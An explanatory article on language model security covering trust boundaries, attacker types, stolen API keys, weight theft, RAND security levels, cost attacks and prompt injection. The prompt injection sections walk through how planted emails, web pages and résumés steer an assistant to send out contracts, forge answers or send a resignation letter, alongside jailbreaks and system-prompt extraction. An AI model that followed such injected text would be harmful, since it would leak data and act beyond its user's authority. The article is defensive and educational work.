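# Security of Language Models: Unauthorised Access, New Attack Surfaces and Security Evaluations

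## Cybersecurity basics and the parts of a language model system

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a large body of text how to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots, coding assistants and office assistants are all built around one, but the model is only part of the product. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) uses the term "large language model system" for one or more models together with their instructions, document search, memory, tools, monitoring and human operators. As with any other computer system, security means that nobody reads it, changes it or stops it without permission. Some attacks on these systems date back to the first shared computers, while others are possible because the system takes in ordinary language from many sources and acts on it.

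### What security protects

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes three kinds of security violation: unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification, and unauthorised denial of use. The corresponding goals are now called confidentiality, integrity and availability, and they appear in the US legal definition of *information security* that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reproduces in its glossary. In an airline's booking system, confidentiality fails when a stranger reads the passenger list. Integrity fails when someone moves a passenger to another flight without permission, even if that person never sees the rest of the record. Availability fails when someone crashes the system and the check-in desks cannot use it.

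"Unauthorised" here means contrary to the wishes of whoever controls the information. Saltzer and Schroeder thought the biggest complication was that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user. They also noted that preventing all unauthorised use is "a negative kind of requirement". To prove that a system meets it, its designers would have to show they had anticipated every possible threat. No finite set of tests can show this, so a defence that stops every attack in a study may still fail against others.

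Authentication checks that people are who they claim to be, for example by asking for a password. Authorisation determines what they are then allowed to do. An airline reservation agent who has entered the correct password might be allowed to make and cancel bookings but not to print the passenger list.

Least privilege is the rule that each user and each program gets only the permissions its job needs. For example, a program that prints payslips needs permission to read salaries but not to change them. NIST's *least privilege* entry extends the rule to processes that act on behalf of users, so it covers an assistant that opens its owner's mailbox.

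A trust boundary is a line in a system where data or requests crossing it need to be checked before anything relies on them. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* gives the line between the public internet and a private network as an example. An online shop ignores such a boundary if it accepts the price sent by a customer's browser without looking it up again.

A system's attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can put something in or get something out, a definition close to NIST's *attack surface* entry. A home router's attack surface includes the wireless signal, the settings page and the socket that connects it to the internet.

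A threat model states which attackers a design has to withstand, what they can do and what they want. Saltzer and Schroeder's example shows that whether a password is good enough depends on who is guessing. A four-letter password has 456,976 possible combinations. That may be enough against a person typing guesses at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million guesses a second can go through them all in under half a second.

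### The parts, and what an attacker could want from each

| Part | What it is | What an attacker could want |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The text and examples from which the model learned | To recover private passages, or to plant material that changes the model's later behaviour |
| Weights | The learned numbers that make up the model | To copy them and run the model elsewhere, or to alter them |
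| System instructions | The developer's text that sets the model's role and rules, also called the system prompt | To read trade secrets or passwords in them, or to override them |
| Context | All the text the model has before it when it produces an answer | To extract private material, or to add text that steers the answer |
| Retrieved documents | Files, web pages and emails that the application fetches | To see files beyond one's permissions, or to plant a document that a search will return |
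| Memory | Notes that the system keeps from one session to the next | To learn about the user, or to leave a false entry that affects later sessions |
| Tools | Functions that let the model's output search, send, buy or run code | To borrow the permissions behind them, or to run up costs |
| Logs | The record of requests, answers and tool calls | To harvest the private text in them, or to erase traces |

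Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that the harm from leaked system instructions depends on what the developer put in them. A leak may do little damage if the instructions hold only general guidance on tone and behaviour, but it is a serious breach if they hold credentials. They advise developers to treat the instructions as text that users may well recover, and to keep secrets elsewhere.

The application joins the instructions, the request, the memory and the fetched documents into a single text, and software splits that text into tokens, short pieces that are often a word or part of a word. The model then produces its answer one token at a time, based on the whole sequence. Providers commonly charge by the token, so an attacker who makes inputs or answers longer can raise someone else's bill.

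The more serious consequence is that the developer's rules, the user's request and a stranger's email all arrive in the same form. In *From Models to Services*, a review of 120 studies of models sold as cloud services, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) count the line between these sources as a trust boundary that "has no enforcement point in current models". NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, compares the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can mark the different sources and train a model to give some of them priority. These measures make a wrong response less likely but do not rule it out, whereas a file system's permission check does not depend on how persuasive the request is.

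### One request through a company assistant

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant that can read their email, search shared files and send messages. Microsoft 365 Copilot is a similar commercial product. Microsoft says in its user guidance that Copilot draws on a user's calendar, emails, chats, documents and meetings, and that its access follows the user's existing permissions.

An employee asks the assistant to find what a supplier wrote about a late delivery, compare it with the contract and tell the warehouse.

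1. The employee signs in and types the request. It crosses the boundary between a personal device and the company's service, and the service authenticates the employee there.
2. The application builds the context from the system instructions, the request and any relevant memory, and passes it to the model. If an outside provider runs the model, private text has now crossed the boundary between customer and provider. The company has to take the provider's word for which model ran and how many tokens it used. It also relies on the provider to keep its requests apart from those of other customers on the same machines, which is a boundary in its own right.
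3. The model's output asks for a search of the mailbox. Between that output and the search tool lies a boundary that ordinary software can guard, by checking that this employee may open this mailbox. Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of the attack surface of agents (models that act through tools), describes the model at this point as an "untrusted code generator" whose output needs validation before anything executes it.
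4. The supplier's email and the contract enter the context. This is the boundary with no enforcement point. The email came from outside the company, and a stranger's email could have come in by the same route. The contract came from the shared drive, which sounds safer, but anyone with permission to edit the file could have changed it.
5. The model drafts a message, and its output calls the sending tool. The boundary between output and tools comes up again, now with more at stake, because a message can carry data out of the company. Permission to send email in general does not settle whether this text should go to this address.
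6. The application shows the employee the result and writes the request, the documents and the tool calls to a log. Copies of private text now sit in a second place, and the people who can open the log may not be the people who could open the mailbox.

Before the employee typed anything, the provider had taken training data, model files and software libraries from other suppliers. Zhou and colleagues draw another boundary between the provider and these suppliers.

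*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), a study of the software frameworks that connect models to tools, places the tools and the surrounding program inside the trust boundary and the model outside it. Dehghantanha lists the weights and the system instructions among the components whose compromise would undermine the whole system. The two positions are compatible. A company needs assurance that nobody has tampered with the weights, but it still cannot rely on the output, because an attacker can steer a model whose weights are intact through the text in its context.

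### Kinds of attacker

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang sort attackers into seven categories by the access they have. These reduce to four kinds, and the ordinary outsider should be added as a fifth.

The outsider has no account and tries to get in by stealing a password or finding an exposed server. The survey treats weak authentication and exposed servers as deployment problems and doesn't give this attacker a separate category. This fits the survey's scope, which includes general software flaws only where a language model changes the route of an attack or the damage it does. A company defending a real system has to protect against the other flaws too.

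An ordinary user has an account and can type requests. The survey distinguishes a user who sends prompts and reads the answers from one who sends many prompts and refines them based on the answers. In the company example, an ordinary user could be an employee curious about colleagues' salaries.

An attacker can target an assistant without direct access to it by writing a web page or email that the assistant will later fetch. If the assistant reads an employee's mailbox, anyone who knows the employee's address can do this. Dehghantanha calls this threat "particularly insidious" because the user brings in the hostile text without knowing it. When the system follows such text as an instruction, the attack is a prompt injection.

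Data suppliers act earlier, and may influence the text a model learns from, provide the extra data or add-on files that adapt it to a task, or tamper with model files and plug-ins before they reach the customer. Poisoning means altering the data a model learns from or later retrieves. Finally, insiders have privileged access to logs, instructions, data stores or settings, and can leak or quietly change them.

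These roles overlap. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe an attacker who starts as a user, plants a public web page, waits for the system to retrieve it and uses the result to gain further access.

The survey also groups attacks by where they take hold in a system's life, which it divides into eight stages: data collection, pretraining (the first, general round of learning), later training that shapes behaviour, packaging and supply, retrieval and memory, prompting, tool use, and deployment with maintenance. This division is useful because "poisoning" may refer to training text, a shared document or a stored memory, and a check on one doesn't protect the others. The stage also matters because a sentence that does nothing in a chatbot without tools can be dangerous in an agent that is allowed to write to a database. The survey covers representative papers rather than all of them, so it shows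 where attacks can happen but doesn't estimate how often they do.

The paper adds five goals to the classic three: safety, privacy, fairness, accountability and "agency control". Some of these stretch the idea of security a long way, since a system can be unfair without being attacked. Agency control is the most useful addition for an assistant with tools. It requires that the model cannot exceed the user's intent, the permissions of its tools or the organisation's policy. In the running example, sending a message to the wrong recipient would breach agency control even if every password check had worked.

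Individual studies usually defend against only one of these attackers. *Trident* (2026), a proposed design for securing agents, assumes an attacker who can place any text in emails, web pages and files, knows how the defence works and adapts to it, but cannot change the weights, the system instructions, the policies or the tools. It also assumes that the user is trustworthy. *What Guides the Agent?* (2026) makes the same assumption about the user and assumes an agent that is "honest but vulnerable". These assumptions are reasonable for studying hostile email, but they mean that a good result in either study is no evidence of security against a dishonest employee or a corrupted model file.

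The same problem affects whole fields of research. Zhou and colleagues note that researchers studying jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to break its provider's content rules, assume a malicious user and an honest provider. Those studying prompt injection assume a harmless user and a malicious third party, and those studying encrypted computation assume the provider can't be trusted. Of the 120 studies Zhou and colleagues coded, 44.2% focused on whether the model follows its provider's policy and prioritises the right instructions. Another 13.3% focused on availability and cost, accountability, or whether customers get the model they pay for. The review included only a sample of the studies in the first group, so that group's true share is probably larger.

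### Attacks on a model, attacks with a model, and harmful answers

News coverage and product claims often confuse three questions about AI and security. The first is whether someone can attack the system, as when a stranger's email makes a company's AI assistant send out a contract. The second is whether someone can use a model to attack others, as when a criminal has a chatbot write a convincing fake invoice and sends it to the company. In that case nobody has broken into the chatbot, and it may be working as its provider intended. The third is whether a model gives harmful answers to users who ask for them, such as instructions for making a weapon.

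*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a preliminary NIST draft (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), has separate headings for the security of AI systems ("Secure"), attacks that use AI ("Thwart") and the use of AI in cyber defence ("Defend").

Harmful answers are harder to classify. NIST's 2025 taxonomy lists four goals for attackers of generative systems: disrupting availability, violating integrity, compromising privacy and enabling misuse. It defines enabling misuse as deliberately getting around technical restrictions that the system's owner has imposed. Under this definition, a jailbreak is a security matter because the user defeats a control. A harmful answer that the user got without bypassing any control is a failure of policy or training rather than the result of an attack.

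The terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" are not used consistently. NIST classifies jailbreaks as attacks by the system's main user, while Hashemi Natanzi and Tang say that jailbreaking can be a subclass or a goal of prompt injection. For the company assistant, the practical difference is that the user is the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in an injection through email. The action that the attacker wants in such an injection may also look innocent. Forwarding a contract breaks no content rule, so a model that refuses every request for weapon instructions may still send the contract to a stranger.

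## Unauthorised access to the model, its accounts and its stored data

Unauthorised access means reading, changing or using a system or its data without permission from someone entitled to give it. The definition applies however easy the access was, so it covers reading an unsecured database without permission as well as breaking into a data centre.

Someone who steals a model's weights gains unauthorised access to the developer's data, and every later run of the copy is an unauthorised use of it, even on the thief's own machines. Using a stolen API key is also unauthorised, though less obviously so. An API (application programming interface) is the channel through which other programs reach the model, and an API key is a string of characters that a customer's software sends with each request so that the provider knows which account to charge. A thief's request passes authentication because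 the key is genuine, but the account's owner never agreed to it. Leaving a database without a password doesn't give others permission to read it. Whether an insider may copy the weights depends on what their permission covers. An engineer may be allowed to run tests on the weights but not to copy them to a personal drive, and a colleague's approval would change this only if the colleague had authority over the weights.

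The definition excludes some serious failures. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that contractors used the company's models for eleven months without the filters that should have blocked help with biological weapons. This was a failed safeguard rather than unauthorised access, because the contractors had permission to use the models.

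### Stolen keys and accounts

Google's threat intelligence group and its security firm Mandiant described an underground market for model credentials in Google Cloud's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026). LLMjacking is the theft of an organisation's paid access to a model, usually with a stolen key. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026), a security engineer's summary of the findings, reports that some victims incurred more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day, and some reached $1 million before the access ended. These are extreme cases and don't indicate what a typical theft costs.

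TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* (2026) explains that thieves run their own work on the stolen accounts or set up relay services for other people. David describes one such service, Jet Night, which sells an "unlimited" plan for about $60 a month and which Google believes runs on stolen keys. Its customers also take a risk, because an intermediary sees every prompt and answer and could substitute a different model for the one it advertises, as Zhou and colleagues point out.

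Attackers can also use stolen access to commit further crimes. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* that the security company Bitsight found stolen keys powering an autonomous hacking tool on sale in criminal forums. The key's owner pays for attacks on strangers, and the provider's records link the attacks to the owner's account.

In April 2026, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained an API key. The key gave access to several models, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release because of its hacking ability. These details come from *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's report of the same name. The contractors could reach Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks. Anthropic closed off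 the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and reported that the contractors had reached no weights or customer data. The two weeks of access matter more than the quick response, because traffic from a stolen key looks like a customer's.

Anthropic has also seen intruders use a customer's compromised account or key to attack that customer's systems. It caught several of these attacks only by comparing many requests over time. This is one reason it is moving towards 30-day data retention for its most capable models, including for customers whose contracts had promised no retention. Keeping this data creates a larger store of private text, which must also be protected.

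### Exposed conversations

In January 2025 the cloud-security firm Wiz found a database of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek open to the public internet with no password. Fortune (2025) reported that the researchers found it "within minutes" of starting to look. The database held a large volume of chat history along with internal data, and any visitor had full control over database operations, so could have altered or deleted records as well as read them. The discovery does not establish whether anyone with malicious intent had accessed the database before Wiz.

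A password would have prevented this failure, which did not depend on a language model. The model does affect how much such a leak can reveal. The designers of an airline's database know to guard the passport number field, but chat history is free text into which people put contracts, medical worries and code containing passwords, so its owner has to treat all of it as sensitive.

### Why weights are an unusual asset

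The weights are small relative to their value. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US research organisation RAND (2024), cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates the size of such models in terabytes, and one person can carry a drive that holds a few terabytes. Anyone who has the file has the product of the computing, data and research that went into the model. To use it, a thief still needs computers to run it on and the model's architecture, which it may be possible to work out from the weights. RAND put the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

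A few terabytes is a lot to send over a network, though, which helps the defender. A 2-terabyte file takes about four and a half hours to send over a connection of one gigabit per second. If the operator caps outgoing traffic at a hundredth of that rate, the same theft takes more than 18 days, during which somebody may notice it. The defender has no such advantage in protecting the research behind a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that design know-how is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that some of it can leak in a brief conversation.

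A company can encrypt a backup of the weights and store the key securely, but a running model needs its weights in working memory, where ordinary storage encryption no longer protects them. One remedy is confidential computing, in which the hardware protects data even while a processor works on it. RAND's experts agreed that this was the most promising next step for securing weights, though it was not ready for production in mid-2024. Most jobs don't require the full weights file, so a simpler measure is to let staff work with the model through an interface that doesn't give them access to it.

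A theft of weights can't be undone, because the provider can't revoke a copied file the way Anthropic could cancel the contractors' key. The thief can run the model without monitoring or content filters, and has no account for the provider to close. RAND counts one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably a second, citing press reports on a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

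### RAND's five security levels

Companies had been promising security "appropriate" to their models without a common definition of the term, so RAND defined security levels, each by the attacker it should stop.

| Level | Attacker it should probably stop | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | Least privilege, a second login factor, basic staff training |
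| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Weights kept only on servers, logs of sensitive actions, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Copy-resistant interfaces, approval by several people, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on output rate, confidential computing, four independent layers |
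| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network except in production use, eight independent layers |

The authors interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They listed 38 ways to obtain a model's weights and, with the experts' help, rated from 1 to 5 how feasible each was for each class of attacker. They generally assigned a protective measure to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on the attack it addresses.

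The levels are based on expert judgement, and nobody had tested whether a system with the SL3 measures stops a criminal syndicate. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed fundamentally about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a leading state's most important operations. RAND concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible". The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) begins to turn that level into requirements for AI data centres, but building a data centre that meets them will take further work.

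### What laboratories say about their protection

Anthropic's August 2026 document covers the security of model weights in an appendix. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company claims protection against criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It treats sophisticated insiders, and states that use novel chains of previously unknown software flaws, as out of scope. It says no developer of frontier models is currently secure against them.

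Anthropic calls its security standard ASL-3, for "AI Safety Level". The number doesn't correspond to RAND's SL3, and the difference matters most for insiders. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report defined "sophisticated insiders" as people who have persistent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. This covers everyone whose job brings them near the weights. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders, so ASL-3 is meant to provide less protection against them.

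Leaving an attacker out of scope doesn't mean leaving the door open. The ten controls that the company lists would obstruct insiders as well:

- A second employee must approve any request for access to the weights.
- Staff log in with hardware keys, on devices that the company has approved, and those devices run only approved software.
- Privileged cloud sessions expire after an hour, and the system rejects sensitive operations from unapproved network locations even when the credentials are valid.
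- Technical rules stop anyone from saving weights to storage outside the company's perimeter.
- The company separates its networks by sensitivity, watches them centrally for anomalies and limits the rate at which data can leave.

The limit on outgoing data is the control most specific to weights. When Anthropic introduced it in 2025, as one of more than 100 controls, it described the limits as preliminary and expected to tighten them until a thief could hardly finish copying the weights before being noticed. The current limits are not public. The August document attaches caveats to six of the ten controls, but Anthropic redacted all six caveats and did not identify which controls they apply to. Outsiders can check that the list is sensible but not how well any control works.

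Anthropic expects protecting its model weights to get harder, partly because it is renting computing capacity from more providers, whose security varies. It also thinks that attackers are improving faster than defences, and that closing off other ways of exploiting its models makes stealing the weights more attractive. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* (2026) argues that better models are more tempting to steal, citing Mythos Preview, whose ability to find software flaws would be valuable to a hostile state. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers ASL-3 inadequate for the company's strongest unreleased model. Anthropic also recommends stronger protection for the industry than it currently has itself. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, it recommends RAND's SL4 and safeguards against insiders up to and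 including the chief executive.

Less detail is public about other laboratories. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that 11 companies' published policies cover weight security. These policies are commitments and don't show which controls are in operation. In an earlier statement quoted by VentureBeat, OpenAI stressed that outsiders can reach its most capable models only through an API, so the weights stay under its control. This keeps customers from holding a copy of the weights but doesn't stop an intruder or an employee from stealing them.

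### Attacks on availability and cost

Attackers have long taken websites offline by sending more requests than the servers can handle. Against a language model they can need fewer requests, because a single one can trigger a great deal of computation. The operator often pays for that computation by the token, so an attack can also run up the operator's bill. Zhou and colleagues treat availability and cost as a single security goal, and count computing capacity, usage quotas and billing among the assets to protect.

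The daily bill is the number of requests per day times the tokens per request times the price per token. Suppose a company pays $10 per million tokens to run a public chatbot. An ordinary exchange of 2,000 tokens costs 2 cents, so 10,000 exchanges a day cost $200. An exchange of 200,000 tokens costs $2. If an attacker sends 10,000 of those in a day, the bill is $20,000, and a limit on the number of requests would not detect the attack. At 50,000 a day, or one every 1.7 seconds, the bill reaches $100,000, the scale of Google's worst cases.

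The company could cap its spending at $1,000 a day, but at the current pace the attacker would reach the cap in under 15 minutes, and the chatbot would then stop working for everyone. Separate token limits for each user are better, because one account can reach its limit without affecting the rest, but they work only as well as the company can stop one person from opening a thousand accounts.

Agents increase these costs because they typically process their whole context again at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, a 20-step task processes 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 420,000 tokens, more than ten times the 40,000 in the final context. Many providers reduce the cost by charging less for repeated text, but limiting the number of steps helps more.

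### How far ordinary security practice reaches

Most of the cases above are ordinary cybersecurity problems. A password would have closed DeepSeek's database to outsiders. Companies can limit the damage from a stolen key by replacing keys often, restricting what each one can do and setting alerts on spending. Two-person approval for weights works like requiring two signatures on a large cheque.

RAND's list supports the same conclusion. Only five of its 38 attack routes are specific to AI, and two of those, flaws in machine-learning software and compromised suppliers, are familiar security problems that also affect AI systems. The other three are making a model run hostile code through its input and two ways of copying a model through its answers. The count is limited evidence because it covers only routes to the model's weights and doesn't account for how often attackers use each one. RAND's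 experts were also very unsure how feasible the AI-specific routes were.

RAND judged that off-the-shelf products and standard industry principles cannot defend an internet-connected system against a determined attack by one of the most capable states. The problem is not unique to AI, since intelligence agencies have lost secrets this way too. But private companies now hold something these states may badly want, on machines that must stay online to serve paying customers.

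The harder gap is attacks in which nobody breaks an access rule. Zhou and colleagues include inflated costs among the aims of an attacker who controls only a web page, a file or an email. This attacker needs no key or account. For example, a stranger's email could set a company's assistant to work on a long and pointless task. The employee is allowed to use the assistant, the assistant is allowed to open the mailbox, and the provider correctly bills the company for the task.

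## Prompt injection: instructions hidden in text the model reads

In a prompt injection, text from an attacker enters the model's context, and the model follows it as an instruction. For example, a stranger might email a company's AI assistant and get it to work on a pointless task. The attacker can ask for anything the assistant is able to do for its user.

An employee might ask an assistant what a supplier wrote about a late delivery. The assistant's search of the mailbox also returns a message from a stranger, who named the supplier so that the message would appear in the results. Most of it reads like an ordinary delivery notice, but one passage is an instruction to the assistant to send the contract to an outside address. If the model treats that passage as part of its task, it sends the contract in its next tool call.

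### Direct and indirect injection

An attacker can inject instructions directly, by typing them into the application, or indirectly, by planting them in material that the system fetches, such as a web page, a shared file or an email.

Direct prompt injection came to notice first. In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, an OpenAI model, was given a sentence to translate and instead followed an order in the sentence, even when the developer's instructions warned about such tricks. The next day Willison (2022), a software developer, named the attack in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* and pointed out that companies were already building products by pasting users' text into prompts of this kind. That same week a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that answered posts about remote work, and users soon got it to repeat its instructions and post threats.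 Early in 2023 the system instructions of Microsoft's Bing Chat leaked in a similar way, as *Security and Risk Implications of Transformer-Based Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, and Microsoft confirmed that the codename in the leaked text was genuine.

In all these cases the attacker was also the user. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, considered attackers who are not the user and introduced the term "indirect prompt injection". They demonstrated attacks on Bing Chat, on code-completion tools and on test applications of their own. They argued that once a system retrieves documents, processing untrusted text is much like running untrusted code. An attacker can publish the text and wait for a search to find it, send it by email, or trick a user into pasting it. The user may never see it, because software can extract text that isn't visible to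 a person viewing the page.

Greshake and colleagues listed the harms that could follow, including data theft, fraud, false summaries and loss of service. An assistant that both reads and sends email could also pass the hostile text on to other assistants, like a computer worm. They thought criminals would find the method attractive because it requires less skill than earlier attacks on machine learning and almost no knowledge of the model.

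A prompt injection can work even when the attacker's goal is unrelated to the user's request. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a demonstration in which a user asks a browser agent to draft an out-of-office reply. The agent instead follows instructions in an email planted in the inbox and sends a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. It never writes the reply. OpenAI found this attack using a model it had trained to search for such failures, before any criminal was known to have used it.

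### One sequence of text

*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) formally defines the attack. The user's task consists of an instruction sᵗ and data xᵗ. The application returns f(sᵗ ⊕ xᵗ), where f is the model and ⊕ joins two strings end to end. The attacker uses the instruction sᵉ and data xᵉ of a different task to turn xᵗ into compromised data x̃, so the application returns f(sᵗ ⊕ x̃). The attack succeeds if the application accomplishes the attacker's task instead of the user's.

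In one example, a hiring manager uses a model to check whether applicants have three years' experience with a programming tool. An applicant adds an instruction to their résumé that makes the model answer yes regardless of their experience. The applicant can't change the manager's instruction or tamper with the model, and doesn't know which model the application uses. A system that fails against such a limited attacker would also fail against a better-informed one.

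An office assistant has two sources of legitimate instructions, so it helps to split sᵗ into the system instructions s and the user's request u, and to write d for the outside data. Restated in these terms, the application joins s, u and d into one sequence, and the model draws its answer y from the probability distribution p(y | s, u, d). It does so one token at a time:

p(y | s, u, d) = p(y₁ | s, u, d) × p(y₂ | s, u, d, y₁) × p(y₃ | s, u, d, y₁, y₂) × …

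*System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the same product for a system prompt and a user's query. Every token of the stranger's email can affect every token of the answer, including those in a tool call.

The commas in the formula are slightly misleading, because the model receives a single sequence rather than three separate inputs. If the application simply joined the parts, moving the last sentence of the employee's request to the start of the stranger's email would change neither the sequence nor the distribution of answers. Developers therefore put markers between the parts. *SecAlign* (2024), a method for training models to resist injection, uses an input format with one marker before the instruction, another before the data and a third before the response. But the markers are themselves part of the sequence, and nothing in the format ensures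 that the model treats the marked parts differently.

Developers also rank the sources, placing system instructions above the user's and the user's above anything in third-party content. *On Task, Off Track* (2026), a benchmark of injection attacks, uses this ranking to define a correct answer. The assistant is judged on the original task and its fixed constraints, and an injected instruction can neither redefine the user's request nor authorise further actions. Evaluators can use the ranking to judge which answer was right, but the model can still produce a different one.

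The benchmark also distinguishes the injected instruction from the outcome the attacker wants. This helps with a case that Liu and colleagues' wording leaves out, in which the assistant does the attacker's task as well as the user's, rather than instead of it. For example, the assistant might answer the delivery question perfectly and also send out the contract. The employee has no reason to look further because the answer was good.

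### The difference from a jailbreak

Willison (2024) complained that people kept writing "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces Willison's definitions, in which prompt injection is an attack on an application that combines its developer's trusted instructions with untrusted text, while jailbreaking is an attack on the safety filters built into the model. Under these definitions, someone who talks to a model with no developer's instructions in its context can jailbreak it but cannot carry out a prompt injection.

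| | Direct prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the hostile text | A user of the application | Someone outside the conversation | A user of the model |
| What it gets around | The developer's instructions | The user's request and the developer's instructions | The provider's rules on content |
| Who is the immediate victim | The developer or operator | Usually the user | The provider, and whoever the harmful answer is used against |
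| Example in a company | An employee gets the assistant to print its system instructions | A stranger's email makes the assistant send out a contract | An employee gets the assistant to explain how to build a weapon |

One message can be both a prompt injection and a jailbreak, since a user may override the developer's instructions to reach forbidden content. This may be why two widely used catalogues of attacks, the OWASP Top 10 for language model applications and MITRE ATLAS, list jailbreaking under prompt injection. Pillar Security, a company that sells AI security products, accepts that the grouping has some logic but complains that vendors advertise "prompt injection protection" without specifying which attacks they mean. A customer worried about hostile email needs to know, because the vendor may have tested the product only on users seeking forbidden answers.

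### The comparison with SQL injection

Programs send commands to databases in a language called SQL. Suppose an airline's website finds a booking by inserting whatever the visitor types as a surname into a SQL command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead can change what the command does, and might read or delete every booking. This works because the website has mixed the developer's code with the visitor's data, and the database cannot distinguish them.

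Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The program sends the database a command with an empty slot in it and supplies the surname separately. Nothing put in the slot can change the command's structure, so the database treats a fragment of SQL as a surname and finds no booking for it. The protection works equally well against attacks that nobody has thought of yet, because it doesn't depend on recognising an attack.

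In 2022 Willison wanted a parameterised interface for language models, with one parameter for the instructions and others for the data. A reader pointed out that one GPT-3 model already took instructions and input separately, and that injections in the input still worked. Separating the two doesn't help if the model then interprets both in the same way. Four days after naming the attack, Willison (2022) admitted in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* to having a solution for SQL injection but no reliable one for prompt injection. By April 2023 Willison considered a parameterised interface "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with the existing architecture.

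The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises on computer security, once suggested that prompt injection might be the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). But two years later, in December 2025, one of its technical directors, David C, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison was dangerous. A database engine carries out instructions and stores or looks up data as separate operations, so engineers can build a barrier between them. A language model has only one operation, predicting the next token, so there is no place for such a barrier. Markers, detectors and training all try to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that doesn't have one.

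Willison's comparison of prompt injection and SQL injection is still right about the cause, since in both, untrusted data ends up acting as a command. David C objects to what people infer from it about the fix. A web developer who believes the two problems are alike will look for the equivalent of the parameterised query, and may buy a product that claims to be one.

David C would rather developers think of the model as a confused deputy, a program that an attacker tricks into using its own permissions on the attacker's behalf. Engineers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". David C therefore advises developers to reduce both the chance of a successful injection and the damage from one, mainly with conventional software that limits what the system can do. If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be unsuitable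 for the task.

David C expects a wave of prompt injection attacks, similar to the earlier wave of SQL injection, if companies build language models into most of their applications without planning for injection. SQL injection dates from the 1990s but peaked around 2010, after most websites had come to depend on databases and few had protected them. It took a decade of breaches to make it rare, even though a complete fix was available.

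### Can anyone solve it?

The argument that no model can be made completely immune has four premises.

1. An assistant has to act on ordinary language. A strict command language would be easier to police, but then employees would have to write programs instead of asking for things.
2. Data can contain instructions, and users often want the assistant to act on them. A supplier's email might ask for an order number in every reply and a copy to the haulier. An employee who tells the assistant to sort out the delivery wants it to comply.
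3. Instructions and data reach the model in the same form, so the model has to work out from the text and its markers which is which.
4. No sure rule separates wanted instructions from unwanted ones. A request to send the contract to an outside address is theft if it comes from a stranger and routine if it comes from the company's lawyer. A filter for suspicious phrases doesn't help much, because an attacker can always find another way to put the request.

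The model must therefore rely on a learned judgement, which an attacker can study and try to mislead. This conclusion depends mostly on the last two premises. A rule never to act on instructions in fetched material would be reliable if the model always followed it, and many companies might accept a less useful assistant in exchange. But a developer who writes this rule into the system instructions only adds more text to the sequence, and still depends on the model to apply it.

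Research on "role confusion" supports this. Willison reports that whether models treat a passage as an instruction depends partly on its style rather than on its position behind a marker. In one dataset, rewording that would hardly matter to a human reader cut the average success rate of attacks from 61% to 10%. That is encouraging for lowering the rate of successful attacks, but a security engineer wouldn't choose a boundary that depends on style.

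Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to prove the argument as a theorem. Their criterion for security is that any two untrusted texts with the same meaning must lead to the same control decisions, however the attacker words or encodes the texts. Control decisions include whether to refuse a request, call a tool or write to memory.

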